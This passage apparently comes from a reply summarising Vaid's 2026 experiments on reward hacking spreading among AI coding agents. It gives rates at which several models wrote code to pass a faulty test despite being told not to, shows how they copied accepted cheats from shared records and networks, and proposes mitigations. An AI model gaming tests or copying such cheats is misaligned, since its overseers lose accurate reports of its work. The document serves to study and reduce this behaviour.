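This reply concerns systems that plan to deceive, but systems can also go wrong together without any plan, by copying what they see others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents, which wrote and tested code rather than giving advice.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled each entry accepted or rejected, and it accepted code that passed the faulty test. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated.

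| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When gpt-5.6-luna worked alone and was told that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents that had an empty record and were not told this cheated in 4 of 68.

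The results support Drexler's advice to use different systems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a team that included it would have had an honest member. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. An owner would therefore have to test the particular models, because using models from different companies does not guarantee an honest member.

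Rejecting bad work does not stop other agents from learning the method if they can still see it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, even though it was nearly always labeled as having failed review. An owner with several advisers could reduce this risk by hiding each adviser's answer from the others until all of them have replied.

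Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, which came close to testing whether agents respond to an action's effects. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. The share fell to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. The drop suggests that acceptance mattered to the agents, either as a reward or as a sign of permission. But most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal, which looks more like using whatever code works.

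Timing also affected whether honest agents could stop cheating from spreading. After a teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was labeled as having passed. If advisers behave similarly, a dissenting adviser should speak before the client accepts a colleague's answer.

One experiment supports the plan to give a Scientist AI no memory. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The gap nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, and the cheating rate fell to 39%.

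Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where no code was labelled as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent proofs spreading through the agents' shared library. It is less clear how much the message board contributed to the 2026 incident at OpenAI. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat.

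Advisers may be less prone to copying than these agents. In Vaid's experiments, cheating was the only way to pass, whereas a medical adviser can usually give a correct answer that the patient accepts. To test this, a researcher could show several advisers the same medical evidence and a colleague's recommendation of drug A, saying in some runs that the patient accepted it and in others that the patient refused. If the advisers recommended drug A more often after an acceptance, their agreement would be weak evidence that it was the right drug.
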